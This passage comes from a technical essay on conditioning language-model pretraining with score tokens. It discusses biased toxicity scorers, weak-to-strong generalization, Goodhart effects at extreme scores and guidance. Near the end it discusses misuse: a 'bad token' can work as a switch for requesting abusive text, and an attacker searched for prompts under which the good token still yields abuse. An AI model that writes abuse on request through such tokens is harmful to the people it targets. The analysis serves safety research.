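With non-toxic prompts, the chance that Perspective scored at least one of 25 continuations as toxic fell from 44% to 17% with the strictest data filter, and to 1% when the team also screened the output.

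The team then had people rate 300 continuations for each method, with at least three raters per text. The average human toxicity rating also fell, roughly in step with Perspective's average. The methods had removed real abuse, so the filtered models had learned at least part of the intended property.

Human ratings differed from Perspective's scores on the texts that still scored badly. As the team made the methods stronger or combined them, people judged a shrinking share of the continuations scoring above 0.75 to be toxic, until most were false positives. Of the strictest filtered model's continuations that scored above 0.5, 30.2% contained the word "gay".

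As a model's output becomes less toxic, false alarms make up a larger share of what a classifier flags, even if the classifier's error rates stay the same. Suppose a classifier flags 90% of toxic texts and 1% of harmless ones (invented figures). If 10% of the model's output is toxic, 9% of the flagged texts are false alarms. If only 0.5% is toxic, 69% are. Once a model is nearly clean, a further drop in its toxicity score may only mean that it has stopped writing harmless text that the classifier wrongly flags. This could account for part of the improvement in Korbak's conditional model, whose average toxicity score was 0.0011.

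Human ratings aren't an exact standard either. The raters' agreement was 0.49, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the agreement expected by chance. People disagree about whether sarcasm and political anger, among other things, are toxic.

### Text by and about minorities

The DeepMind team also measured how well the filtered models predicted different kinds of text. The unfiltered model had almost the same loss on Wikipedia sentences about male actors (3.412) and female actors (3.414). Filtering raised the loss for both, but more for women. Among ethnic groups, the loss rose most on sentences about Hispanic Americans, which the unfiltered model had predicted best. It also rose more on tweets in African American English than on tweets in what the researchers call White-Aligned English. African American English appeared in only 0.07% of the training documents even before filtering.

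Xu, Pathak and colleagues (2021), in *Detoxifying Language Models Risks Marginalizing Minority Voices*, found the same pattern with other methods. (This is a different Xu from the one who led the 2020 chatbot study.) On the medium-sized GPT-2, they tried PPLM, further training on non-toxic comments, screening the output, and GeDi, which combines the model's predictions with those of a second, smaller model. To compare dialects, they used harmless tweets in White-Aligned English and versions of the same tweets in African American English, so differences in topic couldn't explain the result.

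PPLM raised GPT-2's perplexity by a factor of 2.1 on harmless tweets in White-Aligned English and by a factor of 4.3 on harmless tweets that mention a minority. Before any intervention, GPT-2's perplexity was about three times as high on the African American English tweets as on their White-Aligned English counterparts. That ratio rose to almost 400 as GeDi's strength increased.

Crowdworkers also noticed the difference when they compared continuations from GPT-2 with those from the altered models, for 50 prompts in each dialect. All four methods reduced toxicity, but they also lowered quality, and lowered it more when the prompt was in African American English. Every altered model tended to change the subject after those prompts.

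Xu and colleagues trace the problem to the labelled comments that the methods rely on. Annotators who don't know the dialect misread it as toxic. And because a lot of abuse targets minorities, words like "gay" and "Muslim" appear unusually often in toxic comments, so a classifier can use them as a shortcut for detecting toxicity. The team predicted that models with control codes, such as CTRL, would probably show the same bias, but didn't test one.

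That prediction is plausible for Korbak's models because their scorer, a version of Detoxify called "unbiased", was trained on the same public collection of comments as the Berkeley team's classifiers. The name suggests that this version was corrected for bias against minorities, which may have helped. But only 5% of sentences pass the threshold, so even a small remaining bias could keep most sentences with the word "gay" out of the good group.

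The harm would be different, though. Filtering removes most of the dialect from the training data, so the model gets worse at understanding it. Training with score tokens keeps all of it, mostly after the bad token, so the model could still understand the dialect while hardly ever writing it after the good token.

This kind of loss is easy to miss. The DeepMind team proved a bound for screened output, and the same reasoning works for a perfect score-token model. If the scorer gives every text at least a probability ε of passing, Bayes' rule gives

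p(x | good) = p(good | x) · p(x) / p(good) ≥ ε · p(x)

because p(good) can't exceed 1. For a text of n tokens, the loss per token therefore rises by at most ln(1/ε) / n. Suppose a scorer passes only 1% of texts about women and passes everything else. The model would almost never write about women after the good token. Yet on a 100-token text about women, its loss would rise by no more than 0.046 per token. The strictest DeepMind filter raised the loss by 0.17 even on the least toxic documents. A large gap in loss is good evidence of bias, but a small gap tells a developer very little. The same caution applies to the distance from GPT-3, which also compares probabilities and averages over every topic.

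### Recent audits of safety and quality scorers

Newer scorers are often language models, or small classifiers that copy them, and they make different mistakes. Maini and colleagues compared several on web pages that GPT-4o-mini, an OpenAI model, had graded from 0 (safe) to 5 (highly unsafe). The table shows the share of unsafe pages that each scorer caught, with the threshold for "unsafe" set at level 1 or level 3.

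| Scorer | Level 1 and above | Level 3 and above |
|---|---|---|
| Profanity checker | 3% | 9% |
| Llama Guard 3 (8B) | 10% | 26% |
| Small embedding classifier | 77% | 68% |
| Qwen 2.5 (7B) | 89% | 52% |
| Llama 3.1 (8B) | 90% | 78% |
| Qwen and the small classifier together | 95% | 75% |

The Pile's creators used the profanity checker to filter their data, and Llama Guard is a widely used safety classifier from Meta. Both tools' results look terrible, but this is partly because of GPT-4o-mini's instructions, which give a page 1 point for a non-explicit mention of alcohol and 2 for a brief, indirect mention of religious or political beliefs. No profanity checker would catch those, and few people would want it to. The misses are harder to excuse at level 3, which covers insults to social groups and explicit adult themes.

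Llama caught so much partly because it flagged too many pages. Maini and colleagues found that it often gave a 4 or 5 to pages that both GPT-4o-mini and human annotators had graded 0. It gave a 4 to a blog post about motorised sunglasses, with self-harm and radiation as the stated reasons, apparently because the post jokes that the sun is a glowing ball sending radiation at people. A small Qwen model gave a page of Christmas worksheets for kindergartens a 3 for "illegal activity". These mistakes look more random than a bias against one dialect, but if a model often scores jokes about death and disaster as harmful, humour will get the bad token too often.

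The team scored each page of their own data with both Qwen and the small classifier and took the higher score, accepting more false alarms so that they would miss as little harmful text as possible. That makes sense for a filter when there is plenty of text to spare, but with score tokens, the harmless pages flagged by mistake become part of what the bad token means.

Scorers of educational value have their own bias. In the 2026 study by Klimaszewski and Andruszkiewicz, rewriting text in Wikipedia's style was enough to raise the FineWeb classifier's average score. Fan and colleagues got a small gain by putting "Quality Score: 5" in the prompt, which offers some evidence of what a model learns from that classifier. Nearly all of the gain came from a 3.3-point improvement on CommonsenseQA, a test on which results fluctuate. The score rose by only 0.3 points on MMLU, which covers school and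 university subjects, and fell by 0.7 on the harder of two sets of school science questions. If the label had given the model access to better knowledge, the improvement should have appeared on those two tests. However, the data had already been filtered for educational value, so there was little difference in quality left for the label to mark.

### Can a model outdo its scorer?

There is a serious argument that a model can learn the property in spite of a flawed scorer. Burns, Izmailov and colleagues (2023), in *Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, tested whether strong models can learn from the labels of weaker ones. At OpenAI, they fine-tuned a small model on correct labels and had it label new examples, mistakes included. Then they fine-tuned a much larger pretrained model, the student, on those labels. To see how good the student could have been, they also fine-tuned the large model on correct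 labels. Their measure was

performance gap recovered = (student − labeller) / (ceiling − labeller)

where each term is an accuracy and the ceiling is the large model's accuracy after training on correct labels. If the labeller gets 60%, the ceiling is 90% and the student gets 75%, the student has recovered half of the gap. A student that merely copied its labeller would recover none.

Burns and colleagues used 22 language classification tasks, chess puzzles, and a task of predicting which chatbot replies people prefer. When trained on labels from a GPT-2-level model, GPT-4 typically recovered about half of the gap on the language tasks. Adding a loss term that encouraged confident predictions raised this to nearly 80%. The researchers suggest that a large pretrained model already represents the property well, so the labels only have to identify it.

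A model can learn the intended property more easily when the scorer's errors follow no pattern. Suppose a scorer flags 90% of abusive sentences and misses the other 10% at random. A model that learns these frequencies and picks the more likely label will flag every abusive sentence, including the ones the scorer missed.

A model that generates text after the good token doesn't get this benefit automatically. It draws from everything that followed that token in training, including the missed 10%, instead of choosing the likelier label for each sentence. It may be able to classify a sentence as abusive and still write such sentences at the rate the scorer let them through. Common sampling settings reduce this problem a little. Korbak and colleagues sampled only from the most likely tokens that together held 90% of the probability, which would exclude some rare continuations.

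The argument applies better when a developer uses the model's own prediction of the label. In Maini and colleagues' method, the search discards the half of the candidate continuations that the model predicts are most likely to be followed by the warning tag. This step depends only on how the candidates rank. Random labelling errors pull the probabilities closer together without changing their order, so the search can be more accurate than the scorer that produced the tags.

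The effect of introducing the labels during pretraining rather than afterward is less clear. OpenAI's student models had already learned what insults are in pretraining, before they were trained on weak labels. A model trained with score tokens from the start learns about insults and the scorer's systematic errors together. It may still form a sound concept of abuse, since insults resemble each other whatever token precedes them.

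### When the argument fails

The OpenAI results were worst on the task closest to scoring text, predicting which replies people prefer, where the student recovered little of the gap.

Whether a model learns the scorer's errors also depends on how easy they are to imitate. Burns and colleagues point out that their large models may have had no existing representation of a small model's errors, which would have made those errors hard to imitate. They expect future models to represent human behaviour well, including human mistakes, so imitating those mistakes could become easier than learning the intended property. The known errors of toxicity classifiers are already easy to imitate. For example, a model can reproduce one just by learning that the word "gay" makes the bad token more likely.

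Liu, Dong and Lei (2025), in *Does Weak-to-strong Generalization Happen under Spurious Correlations?*, worked out when misleading clues of this kind cause the student to fail. Their example is telling cows from camels in photographs, where most cows stand on grass and most camels on sand. The animal determines the right answer, while the background is a clue that usually works. Pictures with an untypical background form a minority group, whose share is ηₗ in the labeller's training data and ηᵤ in the data it labels for the student.

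In their mathematical model, if the two shares are equal, the student always outperforms its labeller once it has enough labels. If the shares differ, it may not do so however many labels it gets, and its advantage tends to shrink as (ηᵤ − ηₗ)² grows. Experiments on image collections and several pairs of models gave results consistent with this. The team also found a partial remedy that doesn't require identifying the groups. After the usual training, they retrained the student on only the examples where it was most confident, which helped when the shares were far apart.

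Toxicity scorers face a similar mismatch. They are trained on comment sections, where mentions of minorities often come with insults, and then label text from the whole web, where such mentions usually don't. The parallel is loose because the theory concerns regression and assumes that the labeller could in principle have learned the right answer, whereas a style checker could never have learned whether a program works.

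*The Capabilities and Limitations of Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2025) derives upper and lower limits on the student's error, which depend on how accurate the labeller is and how well its stated probabilities match real frequencies. It also warns against training the student for too long, because the student then starts to fit the labeller's mistakes. Pretraining with score tokens labels nearly every one of many millions of sentences, most of which appear only once, so the danger there is systematic errors rather than isolated ones.

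### Tests that could tell

The two outcomes lead to different predictions, so experiments could separate them.

| Test | If the model learned the property | If it copied the scorer's errors |
|---|---|---|
| Grade the output with an independent scorer | Similar improvement on both scorers | Larger improvement on the scorer that did the labelling |
| Ask people to rate the output | People see the improvement | People see less of it, or none |
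| Use texts on which score and property disagree | Harmless text that the scorer flags is likelier after the good token | It is likelier after the bad token |
| Plant an error in the scorer | The error leaves no trace in the output | The output reflects the error |

Researchers have run versions of the first test on models pretrained with labels. In Facebook's 2020 chatbot study, researchers used an older safety classifier to confirm that the Safe token worked. Maini and colleagues graded their models with the classifier from HarmBench, a set of harmful requests. They had not used this classifier to tag their data. After further fine-tuning on maths problems, their model trained on raw web text complied with 38.8% of harmful requests. Rewritten pages, refusals and moral lessons lowered this to 20.0%, and adding the warning tag and the search lowered it to about 8%. The last drop is good evidence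 that the tag captured more than the quirks of the team's own scorers, although the search accounts for part of it.

Perspective would be a weak second scorer for checking Detoxify, because both learned from labelled online comments, and Jigsaw, the Google unit that built Perspective, also released the comments on which Detoxify trained. Tests with right answers avoid this problem. Cui and colleagues' labels came from a language model, but their gains were on maths and programming problems, where an answer's style doesn't affect whether it is correct. This is probably the strongest evidence that a score-conditioned model can learn something close to the intended property, even if part of the gain came from better-presented answers.

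Human ratings are rarer. Facebook's raters found no benefit from the Calm token on provocative conversations. Lu and colleagues' raters saw an improvement with Quark, but Quark is a fine-tuning method. I know of no human ratings of samples from a model pretrained with good and bad tokens.

The test with disagreements would need people to collect two sets of sentences, harmless ones that the scorer flags and abusive ones that it passes, and to keep both out of the training data. For each sentence x, a researcher would then compute

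d(x) = log p(x | good) − log p(x | bad)

A positive value means that the sentence is more likely after the good token. If harmless sentences that the scorer flagged mostly have positive values, and abusive sentences it missed mostly have negative ones, the model has corrected the scorer's errors. Nobody appears to have run this test, though it requires only a trained model and a few thousand labelled sentences. Korbak and colleagues published their code and datasets, so others could retrain the small models if necessary.

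The cleanest test would be to plant a known error in the scorer. The PEP 8 checker would suit this well, because no human raters would have to decide which lines really comply. A researcher could alter it to flag every line that contains a variable called "total", train one model on those tags, and train another on tags with the same number of false flags placed at random. If the first model avoids "total" after the good token and the second doesn't, the first has learned the planted error. Burns and colleagues tried artificial labellers in fine-tuning, but nobody seems to have run this experiment with score tokens. It would take little compute with a 124-million-parameter model.

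A model would almost certainly learn a rule about one word because the rule is so simple. Runs with harder rules, such as flagging "total" only inside a loop or only in files that import a certain library, would be more informative because they could show when the model stops copying the scorer's errors. Repeating these runs with larger models would show whether that point moves, and so whether scale makes a model better at ignoring the errors or better at reproducing them.

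## What happens when the score is set to a value rarely or never seen in training?

A developer who wants a model's best text will ask for a high score, but the highest scores are usually the rarest in the training data. Users may also ask for a score that no training document had, put an ordinary score in front of an unusual prompt, or leave the score out.

| Score at inference | Invented example | What the training data contained |
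|---|---|---|
| A rare value | The top bin, which one document in 1,000 reached | A few examples, along with whatever else they had in common |
| A value never seen | "Quality Score: 9" on a scale from 0 to 5 | No examples |
| A common value with an unusual prompt | The good token before the start of an insult | Many examples of the token and of such openings, but few or none of the two together |
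| No score | A plain question to a model trained on tagged text | As much untagged text as the developer chose to include |

### Rare high scores

What a model writes at a rare high score depends on how documents come to get that score. Suppose that a document's score s is its true quality q plus the scorer's error e:

s = q + e

A perfectly trained model asked for the score s writes documents like those that had this score in training, so its output has the same average quality as theirs. Suppose also that q and e are independent and that both follow the standard normal distribution, a bell curve with an average of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. Then

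E[q | s] = s · Cov(q, s) / Var(s) = s / 2

E[q | s] is the average quality of documents with score s. Here the covariance of quality and score is 1, and the variance of the score is 2 because quality and error contribute 1 each, so average quality is half the score. A model asked for a score of 4 therefore writes text with an average quality of 2, and the other 2 points are the scorer's error. Text of quality 2 is still better than about 98% of the corpus, and in this example average quality always rises with the score.

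Documents quickly become rarer as the score rises. About one in 430 scores 4 or more, and only one in 90,000 scores 6 or more. In a corpus of a million documents, the model would have about 11 examples scoring 6 or more to learn from.

A scorer is also likely to be more accurate on some documents than on others. In *How much do you believe your results?*, Neyman (2023) analyzes this case for medical trials, where a treatment's measured benefit is its real benefit plus noise. In one version, the noise has a standard deviation of 1 in half of the trials and 3 in the other half, and nobody knows which trials are which. The table applies the same calculation to documents.

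| Score | Expected quality, all errors small | Expected quality, all errors large | Expected quality, half of each |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.50 | 0.10 | 0.36 |
| 2.5 | 1.25 | 0.25 | 0.64 |
| 4.5 | 2.25 | 0.45 | 0.52 |
| 10 | 5.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |

In the mixed corpus, a document with a score of 4.5 is probably worse than one with a score of 2.5. Small errors so rarely produce a score that high that the document is almost certainly one the scorer rates erratically. Expected quality rises again at higher scores because no error in this version has a standard deviation above 3. In a more realistic version, Neyman draws the size of the noise from a log-normal distribution, which has no upper limit. Expected quality then peaks at 0.57, at a score of about 2.8, and falls after that. With such a scorer, a developer who asked for a score of 2.8 would get better text than one who asked for 10.

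### Heavy-tailed errors

In the worst case, the documents with the highest scores are no better than average. In *When is Goodhart catastrophic?*, Thomas and Kwa (2023) show when this happens. (Goodhart's law holds that a measure stops being reliable once people aim for it.) They compare the ways a document can reach a high score, where the score is its quality plus an error. If both are normally distributed, a score of 4 is about 55 times as likely to come from 2 points of quality and 2 of error as from average quality and an error of 4, because very large values are so rare in a normal distribution.

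Heavy-tailed distributions, in which extreme values are much less rare, reverse this. If the probability of a value x is proportional to exp(−√|x|), for both quality and error, then a score of 100 is about 63 times as likely to come from an error of 100 and average quality as from 50 of each. It could equally come from a quality of 100 and no error. If the error has the heavier tail, error wins, and as the threshold t rises,

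E[q | s ≥ t] → E[q]

Documents with extreme scores are then no better on average than the rest of the corpus. The result has three conditions:

- Quality and error are independent.
- The error is subexponential, which roughly means that when several such errors add up to a huge total, one of them almost certainly accounts for nearly all of it.
- The error's tail is heavier than the quality's by more than a linear factor, so the chance of an error above t, divided by the chance of a quality above t, grows faster than t.

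If the error's tail is instead lighter than an exponential, as in a normal distribution, expected quality keeps rising with the score. Thomas and Kwa use "catastrophic" to mean that selection achieves nothing. Under their assumptions, selection can't make the result worse than average.

Many text scorers can't literally produce this worst case because their scores have a ceiling. Detoxify's output, for example, never goes above 1. Reward models often have no fixed ceiling, and *Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) measured the tails of some of them. The results were consistent with light-tailed error, although the researchers warn that future sources of reward may be different. The dip in the table above can occur without heavy tails, because a mixture of two normal distributions has light ones. Uneven accuracy is therefore a more likely problem for text scorers than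 complete collapse.

Independence is the most doubtful assumption. One reviewer of Thomas and Kwa's post objects that a measure's errors are nothing like random noise, because a measure usually works in the situations that led people to choose it and can fail completely elsewhere. A comment under the post gives an example in which light-tailed errors also cause trouble. The scorer makes no errors on very good or very bad documents, but large ones on documents with a quality between −1 and 1. Extreme scores then go almost entirely to these middling documents. The comment suggests that expected quality falls back to 0 as the score rises. The limit works out to 1 instead, because documents with a quality near 1 need the smallest errors to reach an extreme score. Expected quality is still limited, whereas it could rise indefinitely if the scorer made the same large errors on all documents.

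Developers can look for warning signs without knowing the true quality of any document. Cunningham (2024), in *Too Much Good News is Bad News*, describes the general pattern with everyday cases, such as a price that gets more attractive as it falls until it becomes suspiciously low. He also gives a formula that, for normally distributed quality with variance σ² and an average of 0, and an independent error of any shape, becomes

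E[q | s] = −σ² · d/ds log f(s)

Here f(s) is how common the score s is in the corpus. Expected quality is proportional to how steeply the curve of log f(s) falls, so it rises with the score where the curve gets steeper and drops where the curve starts to level off. A developer who has scored a corpus can already plot this curve, though the test depends on the assumptions about quality and error.

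### How the model receives the score

The model has at least a few training examples with a rare score, but its output for a score that never appeared in training depends on how the developer represents scores.

A model turns each token into a list of numbers, called an embedding, and training adjusts the embeddings of the tokens that appear in the text. A special token that never appears keeps roughly its random initial values. If training used tokens for bins 1 to 5, nothing marks a token for bin 6 as the next step up, so its effect is unpredictable and there is no reason to expect better text.

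An unfamiliar numeric score still shares its digits with numbers the model has seen. In *Beyond URLs*, the fine-grained quality scores ran from 25 to 50. If the model reads digits one at a time, a request for 62 starts with a digit that never started a score in training, although scores often ended in 2. The model will have learned from other text that 62 is more than 50, but training never required it to apply this to quality scores. In MeCo, invented web addresses improved results slightly, which is somewhat encouraging. But those addresses contained meaningful words, and a larger number helps only if the model has learned a trend it can continue.

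Developers can also feed in the score as a quantity, called a scalar input. Chen, Lu and colleagues (2021), in *Decision Transformer*, did this with the returns in their reinforcement-learning system, multiplying the return R by one learned vector and adding another:

embedding = R · a + b

Any number produces an embedding, and a higher return moves it further in the same direction. But the rest of the network may not respond sensibly to an embedding outside the usual range. Chen and colleagues also rescaled the embeddings to a standard size for the robot tasks, and squashed each of their numbers into the range from −1 to 1 for the Atari games. At very high returns, either step makes the embedding nearly constant, so ten times the highest recorded return may have much the same effect as five times.

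### Asking for record returns

Most of the evidence on unseen values comes from reinforcement learning. In return conditioning, researchers train a policy, a model that chooses actions, on recordings labelled with the total reward that followed, then give it a high total as the target. Chen and colleagues trained small transformers on recordings of Atari games and simulated robots to predict each action from the current state and the reward still to come in that recording. At test time, they gave the model a target total and subtracted each reward as it arrived.

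When the team varied the target return over a wide range, the return the model achieved was highly correlated with the target on every task, and matched it almost exactly in Pong and two of the robot tasks. In Seaquest, a submarine game, setting the target above the best recorded return led the model to exceed that record, and the team concluded that the model can sometimes extrapolate.

The paper's figures for Seaquest seem inconsistent. The appendix gives the main target of 1,450 as about five times the best return in the data, which puts that best return at about 290. But a model that imitated the same recordings without a target averaged 969. An imitator is unlikely to triple the best score in its data, so the two figures are probably in different units. Atari researchers often cap every reward at 1 for training. If the units do differ, the model may have extrapolated much less than it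 seems, or not at all.

Elsewhere the team found that a lower target worked better. For a robot called HalfCheetah, they asked for half of an expert's return instead of all of it, because the recordings contained relatively low returns.

In *Reliable Conditioning of Behavioral Cloning for Offline Reinforcement Learning*, Nguyen, Zheng and Grover (2022) tested target returns beyond the range of the training data. They compared Decision Transformer with RvS, a simpler method in which a plain feedforward network receives the current state and the average reward wanted per remaining step. When RvS was trained on recordings of a two-legged walker with mostly low returns, its results followed the target up to about the best return in the data and then dropped sharply. RvS performed well at high targets when trained on better recordings, and Decision Transformer did so on all three datasets.

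RvS and Decision Transformer were both trained on HalfCheetah recordings from an agent that was still learning, then conditioned on an expert's return. RvS scored −0.4 and Decision Transformer scored 34.5, on a scale where 0 is random movement and 100 is expert level.

Nguyen and colleagues suspected that Decision Transformer kept performing well because its target return is a separate token, which the attention layers can ignore when it makes no sense. The network in RvS always mixes the target with the state. To test this explanation, they modified Decision Transformer to combine the return and the state into one token. Its results then depended strongly on the target and got worse quickly when the target was beyond the range of the data.

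They take this as confirmation, but the rescaling step could also explain it. Rescaling gives an enormous return an embedding of ordinary size when the return has its own token. If the return shares a token with the state, it takes up most of that embedding and leaves little room for information about the state.

In RvS, a target that starts out familiar can also move far outside the training data during a run, because it is the average reward per step still needed to reach the total. Suppose the total is 1,000 over 100 steps, or 10 per step. If the policy has earned only 500 after 90 steps, the target rises to 50 per step. Score tokens don't have this problem because the token in front of a document stays the same throughout.

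For language models, these results suggest that an unseen score in its own token is more likely to have little effect than to ruin the text. That is reassuring for fluency but less so for safety, because if a score meant to produce very civil text has little effect, the model writes ordinary web text. The comparison is also loose. These policies were tiny, and most had one input for the return instead of a set of tokens. A robot may also fall over after a few bad steps, while a language model can still write a good sentence after a bad one.

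A policy may miss a target that is possible in its environment if no recording shows how to achieve it. Zhou, Zhu and colleagues (2023) prove this for return conditioning in *Free from Bellman Completeness*. They consider methods whose policies choose actions based only on the current state and the target. For any such method, they construct a deterministic environment, and data that include every action in every state, where the policy falls at least 0.5 short of the best possible return, with single rewards ranging from 0 to 1. The method fails because its data give future rewards only as totals, and two environments with different rewards can produce the same totals.

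The missing skill is stitching, or combining the good part of one recording with the good part of another. Chen and colleagues did see some stitching in a small puzzle, where 15.8% of the paths their model generated were new combinations of recorded segments. This is consistent with the theorem, which shows only that return conditioning can't guarantee stitching.

Stitching probably matters less for text because it relies on two recordings passing through the same state, and in text every different sequence of words is a different state. A language model can still use the general patterns in its parameters to combine what it learned from different documents, but the theorem is little help in predicting how far those patterns will extend.

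### Evidence from language models

Sodhi, Wu and colleagues (2023), in *On the Effectiveness of Offline RL for Dialogue Response Generation*, applied return conditioning to customer-service dialogue. They generated replies with a fine-tuned model and gave each a reward of 1 if a similarity measure rated it close enough to the human's reply, and 0 otherwise. They then fine-tuned models of 82 million and 355 million parameters on these replies, each tagged with a token for its reward, and asked the models for a reward of 1. Return conditioning and a related method, fine-tuning only on the best replies, raised the average reward by 1.5% to 5%, depending on the dataset.

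This experiment uses only two values, so it stays within the range of the data. Sodhi and colleagues note that the method needs high-return examples from the same starting point, and that the number needed grows exponentially with the length of the text. A long document of record quality is therefore much harder to get than a short reply of record quality.

*Extrapolative Controlled Sequence Generation via Iterative Refinement* (2023) aims for values beyond the range of the training data, on both language and protein-design tasks. Its method improves a sequence through repeated small revisions instead of trying to reach a distant value in one step. It considerably outperformed existing methods of controllable generation, which suggests that requesting an extreme value in one step works poorly. The paper lists scorers that work in the new range as a future goal. Without one, nobody can tell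 whether a text that scores higher than anything in the training data is better or scores high because of an error in the scorer.

Quark also moves in small steps. Its top token marks a relative rank, so the developer never has to request a value that has no examples. Both methods require repeated generation and scoring, which is practical after pretraining but not during a single pass over trillions of tokens.

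No one appears to have published a test of out-of-range scores on a language model pretrained with scores. Such a test would be easy to run on a model like the one in *Beyond URLs*, by asking for scores of 50, 60 and 90 and having people grade the results.

### Guidance beyond the good token

With only a good token and a bad token, a developer has no higher value to ask for. Guidance offers a way past this limit by comparing the model's predictions under the two tokens and exaggerating the difference. It samples text in proportion to

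p(x | good)^(1+w) / p(x | bad)^w

where w sets the strength. At w = 0 this is the ordinary distribution after the good token. In practice, the developer runs the model twice at each step, once with each token in front, and combines the two predictions for the next word. Image generators use a close relative of this method.

Bayes' rule shows what guidance rewards. Up to a constant, the formula equals

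p(x | good) · [p(good | x) / p(bad | x)]^w

The part in brackets is the odds that a text passes the scorer. A text that would only just pass, or passes only some of the time, therefore becomes less likely relative to one that almost always passes. Guidance can recover some of the distinctions that are lost with a single threshold.

It also strengthens the scorer's biases. In the earlier example of a million sentences, the scorer passed 10% of abusive sentences, 70% of harmless sentences in a minority dialect and 96.3% of other harmless sentences. If w = 1 and the errors within each group are random, a group's share of the guided output is proportional to its share of the corpus times (pass rate)² / (fail rate).

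| Share of output | Good token alone | Guidance with w = 1 |
|---|---|---|
| Abusive sentences | 1 in 470 | 1 in 106,000 |
| Sentences in the dialect | 3.7% | 0.34% |

Abuse and the dialect, which makes up 4.9% of the corpus, both almost disappear. GeDi uses a similar ratio, which may explain why raising its strength hurt performance on African American English so badly in Xu, Pathak and colleagues' study.

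Systematic errors can be worse. If the scorer never flags sarcastic abuse, such text never follows the bad token in training, so the odds in the formula favour it. Guidance would then produce more sarcastic abuse and less of the harmless text that the scorer sometimes flags.

Strong guidance can also damage the writing, because it depends on the ratios between very small probabilities, which models estimate poorly. Suppose the model gives an odd word a probability of 1 in 10,000 after the good token and 1 in 1,000,000 after the bad token, and gives an ordinary word a probability of 0.02 after both. With w = 2, the odd word gets a weight of 1 and the ordinary word 0.02, so guidance makes the odd word 50 times as likely as the ordinary one.

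### A familiar score with the wrong prompt

The good token can be the most common token in the training data and still be unfamiliar next to a particular prompt. For the opening x of a sentence and a continuation y,

p(y | x, good) = p(good | x, y) · p(y | x) / p(good | x)

If every training sentence with this opening got the bad token, p(good | x) and the numerator are both 0. The training data then don't determine how a model should continue the sentence when given the good token. Two models could both have the lowest possible loss even if one turns the insult into something civil and the other finishes it.

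A different problem arises when sentences with a particular opening occasionally pass the scorer. Suppose that 98% of sentences starting with "Only an idiot would" are abusive, and that the scorer again passes 10% of abusive sentences and 95% of harmless ones. Of 1,000 such sentences, 98 abusive ones and 19 harmless ones get the good token. A perfectly trained model given the good token and this opening would therefore finish the sentence abusively 84% of the time, even though only 0.21% of its output is abusive when it chooses its own openings. A developer can learn very little about prompts like this one from a low average rate of abuse, and Korbak and colleagues' attacker found such prompts by searching for them.

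Developers can avoid part of the problem by keeping the user's words and the model's words in separate sentences. They can score the user's sentence, tag it with the bad token if its score warrants it, and start the reply with the good token. Training on text tagged sentence by sentence already teaches the model to handle this sequence. The approach suits a chatbot, but it doesn't help a tool that has to finish the user's sentence.

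### Prompts with no score

A model trained only on tagged text may do badly without a tag, as Gao and colleagues found when the tags were web addresses. Including some untagged text in training, as in MeCo's final phase, fixes the problem.

Leaving tags off a random sample of the corpus, as Korbak and colleagues did with 1% of sentences, prepares the model for untagged prompts but doesn't make its answers good. The model learns to continue untagged text in the style of the whole corpus, including its abuse. A user who forgets or removes the good token then gets something close to an ordinary pretrained model. Prabhumoye and colleagues saw most of the reduction in toxicity disappear when they left out the instruction.

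How a model behaves without a tag can depend on which training text was left untagged. Maini and colleagues put their warning tag only in passages that might be harmful, so untagged text was mostly harmless. A developer with a good token and a bad token could get a similar effect by omitting tags only from sentences that pass the scorer. The model would then behave without a tag much as it does with the good token, and any errors the scorer makes would affect both.

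### Choosing a score to ask for

The simplest precaution is to request only scores that many training documents had. A developer can enforce this by replacing any higher request with the highest common value, or by putting the same number of documents in each bin, as Quark does. Both methods prevent requests for unseen values, but the highest common value isn't always the best one. Nguyen and colleagues found that RvS did best with a target of 80% of the highest recorded return on one of the walker datasets and 100% on the other two. Cui and colleagues' top label for code led to more import errors than the second-lowest one. Developers have to find the best value by testing with a measure other than the scorer, because the scorer by definition rates top-scoring text as best.

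Developers can also teach the model what to do with scores above the training range. Nguyen and colleagues raised the returns of the top 5% of recordings by random amounts, so that they exceeded the highest return in the data, and trained the policy to take the same actions as before. The policy thus learned to respond to targets above the range with the actions from the best recordings. They also made recordings with high returns appear more often in training. Together, the two changes raised RvS's average score over nine datasets from 64.6 to 76.5. The second change raised Decision Transformer's average from 66.7 to 71.9.

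A version of this method for text would label some documents from the top bin with scores above the scale. This should make requesting such scores harmless, but it gives the model no examples of text better than what is already in the top bin. If the scorer overrated many of the documents in that bin, the model also learns to write text like them whenever someone requests a score above the scale.

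Another option is to let the model propose the score. In a puzzle about finding the shortest path through a network of 20 points, Chen and colleagues trained their model on 1,000 random walks and had it predict the return as well as the actions. When choosing a return, they multiplied the model's probability for each path length k by a preference for short paths:

P(k) ∝ P_model(k) · (T + 1 − k)^10

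T is the maximum path length, which was 10. If the model assigns lengths 3 and 6 equal probability, the preference makes 3 about 110 times as likely to be chosen as 6. If the model assigns nearly zero probability to a path of length 3 from the current point, that length will rarely be chosen despite the preference. The generated paths were close to the shortest possible, although the model had trained only on random walks.

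The same method could work for a language model that learns to predict its score tokens, as Korbak and colleagues' models did. After a half-finished essay by a beginner, the model might assign a reasonable probability to the fourth of five quality bins and almost none to the fifth, so the developer would ask for the fourth. The result depends on how well the model estimates the probability of unusual scores and how strongly the developer favours high ones.

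The method is flawed for safety because the most plausible score after a page of insults may be the bad token, which no developer wants to use. However, if the model gives the good token a very low probability after a prompt, the developer knows that the token would be unfamiliar there and can have the system decline to answer.

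## What can go wrong with a model that also knows how to produce low-scoring text?

A model trained on tagged abuse gets much more practice at writing it than a model trained on text with the abuse filtered out, and anyone who can enter the token for abusive text can ask for it directly. A commenter on the forum post summarising Korbak and colleagues' results raised this objection, calling the two tokens a "good/evil switch" and not wanting anyone to set it to evil.

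An ordinary pretrained model can also write abuse, given the right prompt. With the bad token, the user doesn't need to find that prompt. The rarer the token was in training, the more it can raise the probability of abuse. If it marks only the worst 2% of sentences, it can make an insult up to 50 times as likely as in the corpus.

The team replied that their models did tend to write toxic text after the bad token. For the toxicity model, that text was probably not much worse than ordinary web text, because the token marked about 95% of sentences. The Unsafe token in Facebook's 2020 chatbot had a much stronger effect on the model's output.

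The reader hoped that a model might be less capable after the bad token, because that token also covers glitchy code. Korbak and colleagues hadn't systematically compared the model's capabilities after each token, but said they would love to see it done. The hope seems doubtful for the toxicity model. The team trained separate models for toxicity and code, so the toxicity model's bad token didn't mark glitchy code. That token also came before about 19 times as many sentences as the good token, so the model may well be more capable after the bad token.

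### Removing the bad token

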